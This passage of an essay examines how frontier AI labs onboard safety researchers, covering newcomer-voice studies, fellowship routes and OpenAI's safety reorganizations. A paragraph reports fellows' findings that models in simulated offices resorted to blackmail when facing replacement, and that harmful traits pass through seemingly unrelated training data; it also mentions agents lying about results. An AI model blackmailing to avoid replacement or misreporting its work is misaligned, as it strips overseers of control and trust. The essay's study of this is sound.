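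The decline was smaller in departments where people generally felt safe. As workers stayed longer, individual differences explained more of the variation in how safe they felt. A lab can therefore probably help its safety hires most while they are new. Edmondson and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcing psychological safety might especially benefit new employees.

Newcomers' warnings rose over eight months, which is compatible with newcomers feeling safest at the start. All eight months fall within the first year, when the health care workers felt relatively safe. Newcomers may also need time to learn what to warn about. Marta may be willing to criticize anything in her first week but unable to recognize a bad test until her third month. If both studies apply to her, she might be most useful as a critic for only a fairly short period, after she has learned enough to find serious problems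 and before raising them starts to feel dangerous.

Other studies have mixed findings on how psychological safety changes with time in the job. *Psychological safety, job satisfaction, and the intention to leave* found that early-career physicians in Germany who had been in their jobs longer felt less safe. They felt safest with their peers and least safe with their leaders, who are usually the people a warning has to reach. But *Psychological Safety in Ghana* cites earlier research in which longer service correlated with more safety (about .27).

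The Ghana paper's explanation is that experienced employees know what they are allowed to do and what happens to people who go further. If so, an employee could feel safe because she has learned which subjects to avoid. If a lab's surveys showed that its evaluators felt safer each year, the lab couldn't assume that they would also warn it more often.

### Whose warnings managers take up

How managers respond also matters, because a warning doesn't protect anyone if everyone ignores it. In *When newcomer voice is (not) endorsed*, Reissner, Guenter and De Jong (2025) studied whether socialization affects how much support newcomers' suggestions and warnings receive. According to the Maastricht summary, a study on this question in the dissertation found that managers were more inclined to embrace issues raised by newcomers who understood the organization's goals, people and politics.

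Being well socialized therefore probably makes a warning more likely to succeed, although the summary refers to issues in general, and the advantage could be larger for suggestions than for warnings. Marta, for instance, will make a better case once she knows that the head of product worries about delays and the head of security about break-ins. Her manager may also trust her more after six months of sound reports.

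But a newcomer who understands the politics may also choose issues that her manager is willing to hear. Her success rate would then rise even if nobody had become more receptive. Suppose Marta raises ten problems in her first months and her manager acts on two. Later she raises only four that she expects him to welcome, and he again acts on two. Her success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, but the lab fixes no more problems than before.

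An experiment can rule this out by keeping the message the same. In *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, Kane and Rink (2016) had 61 groups of three students fold paper sailboats on a small production line. After three rounds, a newcomer who secretly worked for the researchers replaced one member and proposed a better routine with fewer folds. She described it either as what "we" should do or as what "I" knew and "you" should do. Half the groups believed she was joining permanently, and the rest believed she would soon leave.

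| Newcomer | Groups that adopted her routine when she said "we" | When she said "I" and "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Temporary | 10 of 15 (67%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

In the sailboat experiment, permanent newcomers who sounded like members of the group were more than twice as likely to change how it worked as those who didn't, though both offered the same routine. For temporary newcomers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Kane and Rink concluded that groups want to accept a permanent newcomer before they use what she knows, but care less about accepting a temporary one. A related experiment, in which 118 students read about an imaginary newcomer, supported that explanation. However, the sailboat experiment had so few groups that the difference between the 38-point gap for permanent newcomers and the 17-point gap for temporary ones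 could also be due to chance. "Permanent" also meant staying for two four-minute rounds, and adopting a faster way to fold a boat put nobody's career at risk.

Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that when members criticized their group, people judged them more harshly if they had previously broken its norms. If Marta has been careless about the access rules, her colleagues may hold that against her when she criticizes a launch.

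The organization's culture also affects how people see a critic. *How organizational cultures shape social cognition for newcomer voices* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that in more individualistic cultures, newcomers who challenged things gained more of a reputation for competence. At such a company, Marta might not need to fit in as much before people took her seriously.

Even a manager who agrees with a warning may not be able to fix the problem alone. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* (Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2024) surveyed 14,943 health care workers in 2019 and 2021. Those who felt safe to speak up reported more progress on patient safety, and the link was stronger where colleagues treated problems as shared. An evaluator's influence therefore depends partly on whether engineers see a flaw in a model as their problem too, however well she fits in.

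### More warnings or more influence

Integration may therefore reduce the number of warnings a newcomer gives while making managers more likely to act on each one. In a simple model, the number of problems that get fixed is the number she raises multiplied by the share that managers act on. If fitting in halves the number she raises, that share has to double for the same number of problems to get fixed. None of these studies estimated both figures for the same warnings, so they don't show which effect is larger.

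Managers could also act on more warnings in total but fewer of the serious ones. Suppose Marta notices ten problems each year. Eight are routine, such as a mislabeled log file, and two are serious enough to delay a launch. Before she fits in, she raises all ten, and managers act on 20% of them. Once she fits in, managers act on half of what she raises. She still raises every routine problem but mentions only one in ten of the serious ones, because those would anger people she now likes. Managers then act on about four of her warnings a year instead of two, but the average number of serious problems they act on falls from 0.4 a year to 0.1.

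| | Routine problems fixed per year | Serious problems fixed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before she fits in | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| After she fits in | 4.0 | 0.1 |

On these invented figures, the number of problems fixed about doubles, from 2.0 to 4.1, and her manager would reasonably say she had become much more effective. But serious problems now get fixed once every ten years instead of once every two and a half. The slower rise in warnings that Reissner and colleagues found would be worrying if it reflected a change like this, but reassuring if newcomers were only dropping false alarms.

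A well-integrated newcomer might also hold back objections on purpose. Kane and Rink cite an argument from 1958 that groups accept dissent in proportion to the credit the dissenter has built up with them. Li and Sekiguchi's *A Social Cognitive Framework of Newcomers' Extra-Role Behaviors* proposes a theoretical model in which newcomers start by helping colleagues and only later speak up. Marta could follow this strategy, saying nothing about the log files so that people will listen when she objects to a launch.

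That could work very well, but she might also keep waiting for a more important launch, or find after three years that she no longer wants to object. Until she uses the credit, her colleagues can't tell whether she is saving it or has given up, and she may not be sure herself.

### Why these studies don't measure strategy challenge

The usual voice questionnaire measures whether people help their part of the organization work better. Of the ten items that Sijbom and Koen list, eight refer to the respondent's work unit, and the other two concern colleagues' undesirable behavior and coordination problems. Marta could score well by telling management that two teams are running the same tests, but none of the items covers telling the chief executive to cancel the next model.

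One item covers suggestions that "help the unit reach its goals". Someone who challenges strategy thinks some of those goals are wrong, so a stronger argument from her would fit the item less well. Adding a few questions about bigger subjects wouldn't be enough, because the questionnaire is written as if the organization's purpose were settled.

Questions about psychological safety have a similar limit. Bahadurzada and colleagues asked whether people could report mistakes and raise safety concerns, whether caregivers would speak up about threats to patient care, and whether they felt free to question those with more authority. The last question comes closest to measuring willingness to challenge an organization's strategy. But a nurse who feels free to question a surgeon's decision may not be willing to say that the hospital should close its surgical department.

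The findings about influence may not apply to strategy either. Marta's manager can replace a bad test if she persuades him, but he can't stop the company from training a model. Integration might give her a lot of influence over what her manager controls and very little over what the executives have already decided.

Researchers could survey safety hires on whether, in the past year, they had doubted that the lab should build its next model. They could then ask those who had doubts whom they told and what happened next. Without the first question, researchers couldn't distinguish newcomers who agree with the strategy from those who have decided not to mention their doubts.

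## How frontier labs bring in safety researchers

Safety researchers can join a frontier lab by applying for a job, as Marta did, or by first spending several months in a fellowship or residency. No published survey appears to have measured which socialization tactics they encounter on either path. The closest substitute is what the labs and their partners tell applicants, which is fairly good evidence about schedules and workspaces but poor evidence about how colleagues react when a newcomer disagrees with them.

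### Six ways in

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot to fund 10 to 15 people for six months. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Staff researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor. In a posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and desks in shared workspaces in Berkeley or London, which mentors would visit. Fellows in these cohorts would mainly use open-source models and public interfaces.

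OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April, and the first fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and a cohort of peers. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which also runs the workspace for Anthropic's fellows there. They get a stipend and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems.

Unlike participants in the other programs, OpenAI's residents are employees. *Residency 2026* offered $18,300 a month plus equity for six months on a research team. The program is for people moving into AI research from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and only some of them would work on safety. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that OpenAI took about 30 residents a year and that nearly every resident who performed well got a permanent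 offer. The high offer rate is less informative than it sounds, because residents may have counted as performing well only if they got an offer.

Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* places students with a host team in a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks, at least four days a week. The team may belong to Google DeepMind, Google Research or another part of Google, so the program, too, is only sometimes a route into safety research.

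MATS, an independent nonprofit, trains safety researchers and supplies people to all three labs. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week program in Berkeley and London, where fellows get at least an hour a week with a mentor and support from a research manager who works for MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that its summer cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Some mentors work at labs. For example, MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists projects in London with that company's safety researchers, including one to find out why AI agents lie about their results.

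Finally, labs hire people directly. Google's job posting *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) called for a degree or equivalent experience, three years of work in software or machine learning, and experience with research teams. Safety experience was preferred but not required. A competent engineer could therefore join the safety team and learn what safety work is almost entirely from the people already there.

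| Route | Length | Intake | Status | Access to internal systems | Share the lab later hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | Fellow with a stipend | Mainly external tools | Over 35% of past fellows |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Almost 5 months | Not known | External researcher with a stipend | None | Too early to know |
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | About 30 a year | OpenAI employee | Yes, as the job requires | High, but no figure |
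| Google DeepMind student program | 12 to 24 weeks | Not known | Student in a Google office | Not known | Not known |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, often with a 6- to 12-month extension | 120 in summer 2026 | Independent fellow with a stipend | Not known | No figure for each lab |
| Direct hire | Permanent | Not known | Lab employee | Not known in detail | Does not apply |

In an earlier posting, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. It now reports that over 65% have published and over 35% have joined the company. The lower figures don't necessarily mean Anthropic has become choosier, since some people turn down offers and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

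The best figures on where MATS alumni work cover the whole field, not just the labs. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS had earlier counted more than 200 alumni at a group of organizations that included the three labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Some of those alumni may now be evaluating the labs from outside.

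Both fellowships expect a public result, such as a paper or a dataset. Neither lab states in its announcement whether it can review, delay or block a fellow's paper. If the findings would embarrass the lab, that matters more than the expectation to publish. OpenAI's residents are in a different position because much of the lab's research is confidential.

### Coding the programs

The tables below code each route on the six pairs of tactics. An entry describes the program itself, not the job that may follow.

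| Pair | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective: cohorts with shared workspaces | Collective: a cohort of peers | Collective: large cohorts with seminars |
| Formal or informal | Mostly formal: fellows work apart from regular staff | Mostly formal: fellows work at Constellation or remotely | Mostly formal: workshops, and offices usually outside the labs |
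| Sequential or random | Partly sequential: a project choice, then a mentor match, then a paper | Not known, apart from the final output | Sequential: a research plan, a symposium and a possible extension |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed: four months | Fixed: a published end date | Fixed: a published end date |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial: Anthropic researchers as mentors | Serial: OpenAI mentors | Serial: experienced researchers as mentors |
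| Investiture or divestiture | Not known | Not known | Not known |

| Pair | OpenAI Residency | Google DeepMind student program | Direct hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Mostly individual: rolling start dates | Probably individual: Google matches each student to a team | Not known |
| Formal or informal | Informal: real projects inside research teams | Informal: work alongside a host team | Not known |
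| Sequential or random | Sequential: a starter project, a main project and two presentations | Not known | Not known |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed: six months | Probably fixed: 12 to 24 weeks | Not known |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial: a dedicated mentor | Not known | Not known |
| Investiture or divestiture | Mixed: see below | Not known | Not known |

The details about residents come mostly from Jackie Hehir, who runs the program and described it at an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted. She wanted to match residents to teams that would use the skills they already had, which is investiture. But she also said that a team knows it is getting an "incomplete person" and has to work out how to provide what is missing. That could mean teaching a physicist to train models or teaching her which problems are worth caring about.

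In Jones's terms, the two fellowships and MATS are mostly institutionalized, the residency is mixed, and the student program is probably mixed too. Nobody outside the labs can say which pattern permanent safety staff go through, because the last column is empty, and it would be a mistake to infer its contents from the other five.

Van Maanen and Schein's theory suggests a slightly different reading of the fellowships. Three of its five conditions for content innovation are collective, formal and fixed socialization, and the fellowships appear to meet all three. Fellows also seem to produce new methods for purposes the lab already accepts. But the labs pick people who can do this and ask them for papers, so they might get the same results with any onboarding.

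The residency looks less structured than the fellowships, and OpenAI has made it less structured over time. OpenAI launched it in 2022, moving away from the curriculum of two earlier programs and putting residents on active projects. It later stopped having residents start together in cohorts because research teams' hiring needs changed too quickly. Yet the residency still has known steps, a known end date and a mentor, the three features most strongly linked to a custodial orientation in Jones's survey. That ranking is uncertain, but if it also held for AI researchers, the changes would have done little to make residents more independent.

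The entries for fixed timetables apply to a fellow's time in the program, but her timetable for joining the company is closer to variable. She knows when the fellowship ends but may not know whether a job will follow or who will decide. In the theory, a variable timetable makes it safer for her to agree with her mentor.

The closest match to individualized socialization is a residency outside the labs, which MATS opened in August 2026 for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. Residents start on a rolling basis, stay for 6 to 24 months, and each get an individual onboarding plan. MATS promises them ownership of their ideas and room to take risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". It hopes to attract, among others, MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab, so some residents may still care a great deal about what labs think of them.

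### After the permanent offer

A fellow spends four months working with public tools, mostly among other fellows. If she then joins Anthropic, she becomes a newcomer again. She can presumably see confidential results, and she works with the people who build the models. The onboarding most likely to affect whether she challenges the lab's strategy begins after the fellowship. If the lab puts her on her old mentor's team, she already knows an insider who can teach her the lab's norms.

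Residents experience nearly the reverse. Hehir said one former resident told her that becoming a permanent employee felt no different, except that the work became much faster. A survey that began on the first day of permanent employment would miss the six months a resident had already spent inside the team, but would catch most of a fellow's exposure to the lab's staff. The teams that permanent staff join can also be reorganized. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader in 2026.

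Two newcomers have described parts of this process at OpenAI. One, a mathematician named Hart, worked at hedge funds before his residency and had been at the company for 15 months when he spoke at the 2024 session. He said colleagues believed in the mission and dropped what they were doing to help one another. Most of all, he had learned to be "scrappy", meaning quick to get past obstacles, and he said the culture brings this out because you see other people doing it.

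Hart's account is a clear description of learning from insiders, and what he learned was probably useful. He also advised newcomers who get stuck to find a way through or change the problem to something tractable. That is good advice for most research, but a safety hire who follows it may drop an intractable question that should delay a launch, such as how to test a model that is better at deception than she is at detecting it.

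The other account is from Jonathan Ward, who went through both of OpenAI's earlier programs and was about to return as a researcher on its alignment team. OpenAI quoted him when it launched the residency. He said that a mentor and the company's tools and community had helped him acquire a "research taste" and reach the interesting questions sooner. Taste is close to what Van Maanen and Schein meant by perspectives. A newcomer who acquires it from a mentor gets a sense of which questions are interesting and perhaps of which are uninteresting.

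Neither account generalizes far. OpenAI chose both speakers to attract applicants, and both had done well there. Hart didn't work on safety, and Ward described programs that ended before the company became widely known. People who received no offer, or who left after an argument, might describe the same mentors differently. The accounts also can't show what newcomers experience at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

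### A fellowship as a long audition

A fellowship gives a lab and a fellow four or five months to see how the other works. An ordinary job interview lasts a few hours, and a candidate can hide a good deal in that time. In an earlier fellowship posting, Anthropic sought people who would be interested in a full-time job there and noted that strong performance might indicate a good fit.

The trial period can start even earlier. In MATS's Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects, fellows can pitch their own, and fellows get about a week to try them out. The mentor who pitched a project normally becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones. MATS reports that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone who did the program, the extension and then an Anthropic fellowship could spend 12 to 18 months learning from the lab's researchers before becoming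 an employee.

Suppose Amir, a physicist, is three months into a fellowship and wants a job. He has begun to think that his mentor's whole line of research gives the lab false confidence. He could say so now, which might impress his mentor, or he could finish the paper and raise the concern once he has a contract. Waiting is safer, but by then he will have contributed a published paper to the research he doubted.

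Auditions also make it hard to tell what onboarding does. A lab might have 100 fellows, 20 of whom doubt that it should build its next model. If it hires 40% of the others but only 20% of the doubters, perhaps because some doubters turn the job down, four of its 36 new employees will be doubters. The share of doubters falls from 20% of the fellows to 11% of the hires, though nobody has changed their mind or been treated differently after joining.

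OpenAI's residency may filter people in a similar way at the start. Hehir told applicants that many of the behavioral interviews come back to the company's mission and vision. This probably excludes most people who think the mission is a mistake, though critics who believe in the mission but think the company is betraying it can still get in.

To separate the effects of selection and onboarding, a researcher could confidentially question fellows on their first day and question them all again a year later, even if they had gone elsewhere. If the fellows the lab later hired already differed from the rest on the first day, that would suggest selection.

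### Which temporary newcomers get offers

One study of temporary newcomers suggests that whether auditions favor obedient people depends on how good those people are at the job. *Turning Task-Adjusted Temporary Newcomers into Permanent Employees* (Montani, Bullini Orlandi and colleagues, 2025) began with 627 apprentices from a French business school and their supervisors at 245 firms. The apprentices, mostly in marketing, finance and human resources, alternated three weeks of work with one week of classes for a year. The researchers collected data in four waves and got complete data for 194 apprentice–supervisor pairs. Of those apprentices, 78 (40.2%) received a permanent offer.

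The researchers examined a sequence in which learning the tasks should improve an apprentice's performance, good performance should make the supervisor trust her competence, and that trust should lead to an offer. They expected two things to interrupt this sequence.

Peer divestiture means that coworkers try to change how a newcomer acts and solves problems. Among apprentices who reported little of it, each extra point on a five-point scale of how well they had learned their tasks went with 0.36 points higher performance. Among those who reported more of it, task learning had almost no link to performance (−0.02).

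The other was rule-following, measured by whether an apprentice consistently followed the organization's rules and never questioned them or the supervisor's authority. Each extra point of performance was associated with 0.38 points more trust among apprentices who scored lower on rule-following, but only 0.11 points more among those who scored higher, a figure too small to distinguish from zero. Trust was in turn strongly linked to offers. By the model's estimate, one more point of trust would raise a 40% chance of an offer to about 78%.

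The whole chain held only when peer divestiture and rule-following were both low. Even then its effect was modest, since an extra point of task learning would raise a 40% chance of an offer to about 46% through the chain.

Montani and colleagues advise good performers who want to stay to depart from the rules for constructive purposes, but their results support this only for the best performers, perhaps three in ten. In their model, following the rules more closely went with more trust for apprentices whose performance was below about 4.3 out of 5, and the average was 3.9. Across the whole sample, rule-followers were slightly more trusted (a correlation of .19) and no less likely to get an offer (.05).

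Even the low rule-followers scored about 3.4 out of 5, so their supervisors still regarded them as fairly compliant. The high level of peer divestiture was only 2.6 out of 5. The study therefore compared careful obedience with ordinary obedience, and mild pressure to change with almost none.

If labs resemble these firms, a brilliant fellow could gain by questioning her mentor's rules, while an average one would do better to keep quiet. A fellow in her second month may not know which she is. The analogy is loose, though. The apprentices were about 23 years old, few worked in research, and 69% of the original group dropped out of the analysis. Montani and colleagues also didn't record what the less obedient apprentices did. They may only have asked a supervisor why a form needs two signatures, which is very different from telling a lab to cancel a model.

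### Outside ties and critical papers

These programs can also be seen more favorably, because fellows depend less on a lab than its employees do. They can compare impressions with their own cohort, and those at Constellation may share a building with people whose mentors work for a competitor. An Anthropic fellow who hears at lunch how OpenAI's mentors treat the same objection has a source of cues that Marta lacks. Fellows also leave with work that other employers can judge, and Anthropic reports that many more of its fellows have gone on to safety work elsewhere. Annoying a mentor is therefore less risky for them than for someone whose only reference is an unpublished project.

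Fellows also publish findings that are unflattering to the labs. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where the models could send email and read sensitive information. The models sometimes resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the simulated company's. Other fellows found that a model can pass harmful traits to another through training data that seems unrelated to them, even after strict filtering. Anthropic pays for this work and uses it to advertise the program, which suggests that it wants more than reassurance.

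Anthropic's advertising of the work is also a reason for caution about treating it as a challenge to the lab. Anthropic asks fellows to find dangerous behavior in models, within research priorities that it sets. A fellow who does this well has accepted the role as offered, much like the red-teamer whose manager expects a new attack every week. The blackmail result could support an argument for stopping, or an argument that a company able to find such problems is the right one to continue, and publishing it doesn't commit the fellow to either.

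Some projects bear more directly on the lab's strategy. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists mainly technical topics, and most fellows will work on something that fits a mentor's existing research. But the list also includes conceptual work on automated AI research and on concentration of power, the danger that AI will give too few people too much control. A fellow who studied concentration of power could easily conclude that OpenAI contributes to it. How her mentor responded to her draft, and whether she later got a job offer, would be better evidence about these programs than more papers on misbehaving models.

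Outside ties may also weaken once someone takes a permanent job. OpenAI already requires residents who hold academic posts to take formal leave from them, which at least lets them return. A fellow who went straight from a degree into a year of programs with lab mentors, and then joined a lab, may have no such post to return to. Most of the people who could give her a reference would work in the same industry.

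## Safety researchers inside capabilities teams or in a separate organization

Once a fellow accepts a permanent job, the lab has to decide whether to put her in a capabilities team, which makes models more powerful, or among other safety researchers. That choice largely determines who teaches her the job. OpenAI has changed where it places safety researchers several times since 2023.

### Desks, managers and vetoes

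Arguments about embedding often conflate whom a safety researcher works beside, who manages her, and who can delay a release. Suppose Ruth, the academic who studies how models deceive people, spends her days with the engineers training the next model. Her manager could be the head of that team, who decides her raise and has a launch date to meet, or a head of safety whom she sees once a week. Either way, a committee that includes neither manager might have the power to delay the launch.

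| Arrangement | Works beside | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Fully embedded | Engineers building the model | The head of their team |
| Embedded on loan (mixed) | Engineers building the model | A safety lead elsewhere in the company |
| Safety team within research (mixed) | Other safety researchers | A safety lead who answers to a research executive |
| Separate safety team | Other safety researchers | A safety lead who answers to the chief executive or the board |

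None of these arrangements determines who can delay a release. A lab could give an embedded researcher a veto, or limit a separate team to writing reports.

A newcomer probably learns what to regard as normal mostly from the people she works beside. How much she risks by objecting depends more on her manager, who controls her pay and promotion. A reorganization can change her coworkers without changing her manager, or the reverse, so an announcement that a lab has "integrated" its safety work gives little information about what a new hire's week will be like.

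### OpenAI's reorganizations

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Other staff continued to work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

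The team had its own name and leaders but depended on executives for chips. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised share. Leadership also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. According to these people, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and he stopped working with the team after he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One of them said the shortage had started before then.

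Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said this had begun "weeks ago", so the plan may have come before the resignations. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

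In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had just resigned after more than six years at the company, and the remaining members moved to other teams.

OpenAI had created another small group, Mission Alignment, the month before, and closed it in February 2026. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but the two seem to have had different jobs. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Mission Alignment existed to promote the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, and that it had seven employees when it closed. Its closure is therefore weaker evidence than Superalignment's about what OpenAI thinks of separate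 safety research.

The largest change came in July 2026. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, saw a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

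OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in August, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, different senior people handle different risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether they still count as a team.

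OpenAI had divided this work before. In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that the company's head of Preparedness had moved to another job. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw all safety governance. The committee's leadership rotated every year. A former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company, they "could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. A new hire who couldn't tell either would struggle to object that OpenAI had broken a promise.

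These reorganizations probably affected newcomers in different ways. OpenAI gave people new colleagues when it broke up Superalignment. The July 2026 merger changed who was in charge of safety, but someone who joined a safety team that August may have sat beside the same people as if she had joined in June. Dividing Preparedness by subject could have put a biologist among engineers instead of other risk assessors, but OpenAI hasn't said who sits with whom.

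### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Much less public information is available about the other two labs, though both seem to mix the two arrangements. Google DeepMind groups much of its safety research in a separate organization, which Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan described in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). Their team studied extreme risks from future systems, and a sister team did safety training for the company's current Gemini models. A newcomer to the first team would learn mostly from other safety researchers but have colleagues nearby who worked on a product.

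Anthropic hired Leike soon after he left OpenAI, and has teams for alignment and other safety research. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time. A safety hire there could therefore work entirely among safety researchers, while one of the two people judging her evidence was also responsible for the science behind the models.

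Neither document shows who sits beside whom or how often a safety researcher has delayed a release. Ranking the three labs by independence on this evidence would be unwise, and OpenAI may look the least stable partly because reporters have covered it most closely.

### Early influence or the power to block

Chen argues for integration so that safety staff have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a similar argument after Leike resigned. They wanted a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

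Executives who want to release models quickly have an interest in avoiding conflict between safety researchers and other teams. But The Information reported in 2024 that several unnamed AI safety experts also thought separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". According to TNW, a central risk team can also become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

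The case for embedding safety researchers in capabilities teams is clearest before training begins. Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher, notices that a dataset the engineers are considering would reward the model for hiding its mistakes. If she works on their team, they can replace it in an afternoon. If a separate team discovers the same behavior in the finished model, the fix might take a month and postpone the launch. Because Ruth is asking for a much smaller change, she needs much less power than the separate team to get it made.

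That advantage applies when Ruth objects to how the lab builds a model. It doesn't help much if she thinks the lab shouldn't build the model at all, since no quick change would satisfy her. Working on the team might give her better evidence for that objection, but she would be asking her closest colleagues to abandon their project.

Unnamed critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. One reason is that an executive responsible for both safety and research may have to weigh a safety delay against her own research deadline. She can settle that conflict before anyone more senior hears about it, whereas separate heads of safety and research would have to argue it in front of the chief executive.

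Leike's Superalignment team was separate, as the critics recommend, but he could still do little when executives refused the chips. A separate team has leverage only if it controls something its opponents can't easily take away, such as a budget or a required sign-off on launches.

According to TNW, OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. So the newly merged organization could still hold back a model. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Its written framework for catastrophic risks predated the merger and was meant to prompt this kind of slowdown, so someone may simply have followed the rule. That is a reason to value people who maintain good rules, but weak evidence that embedded staff would object where no rule applies.

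David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years, puts less weight on structure and rules than on culture. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), which summarizes his essay in The Atlantic, he thinks people who hurry from one launch to the next don't have enough time to be careful. The company's answer is that its safety practices are still improving. If Robinson is right, moving to a separate safety team would do little for Ruth, because that team would face the same launch dates.

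### Does embedding make people less likely to object?

The critics' case about leverage concerns what happens after somebody objects. The argument from socialization is that embedded researchers become less likely to object in the first place. It has four premises:

1. Embedded safety hires learn the job mainly from capabilities colleagues.
2. Newcomers adopt the norms of the people they learn from.
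3. Those colleagues treat the lab's strategy as settled.
4. No tie outside the team or the lab offsets their influence.

If all four are true, embedding should make strategy challenge rarer, even at a lab where nobody wants to silence anyone.

Embedded hires plausibly learn from engineers, but no published study appears to have recorded whom safety hires ask for help. Newcomers in Minnesota sought more information when they worked near other people, and the nearest people to an embedded hire are engineers, though she can also message safety researchers elsewhere in the company. If she is on loan, her manager may be a safety researcher too. She is most likely to rely on engineers if she is junior and the only safety researcher on the team. If she works with four other safety researchers, they are effectively a small safety team within the capabilities team.

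There is better evidence that newcomers pick up norms from the people who teach them. Police recruits in Union City came to resemble their older colleagues within about six months. But the recruits were learning the same job as the patrolmen who taught them, whereas the engineers don't expect Ruth to become an engineer. They may expect her to find fault, as doctors expect a ward pharmacist to query a dose, and may think less of her if she never does. She could adopt their hours, jokes and excitement about a good result and still see objecting as part of her job.

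That protection covers only the objections Ruth's colleagues consider part of her job. An engineer who welcomes her warning about a dataset may be baffled when she says the whole model is a bad idea. She could learn from his reaction which kind of criticism belongs to her role, while remaining just as critical of datasets.

Brundage's experience supports the idea that a company influences its critics, but not the idea that embedding them in capabilities teams is to blame. Business Insider reported that he said working at OpenAI had biased his research and made it difficult to be impartial about AI policy. He also described a common feeling at the company that speaking up had significant downsides. But he led a separate team, so if his judgment of himself is right, OpenAI influenced him without embedding him, perhaps through executives, friends or the limits he said it placed on what he could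 publish.

It is easier to check whether capabilities staff treat the strategy as settled, because many have stated their views publicly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An embedded newcomer might therefore hear worries about the pace of development from the people whose models she is testing.

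The signatures don't show that those people would welcome a challenge to their own lab. The statement concerns tools for a slowdown that may or may not prove necessary, so someone can sign it and keep training larger models without contradiction. At Anthropic, employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Many signers may also work on safety, so the total doesn't show how common the view is among the engineers around an embedded hire.

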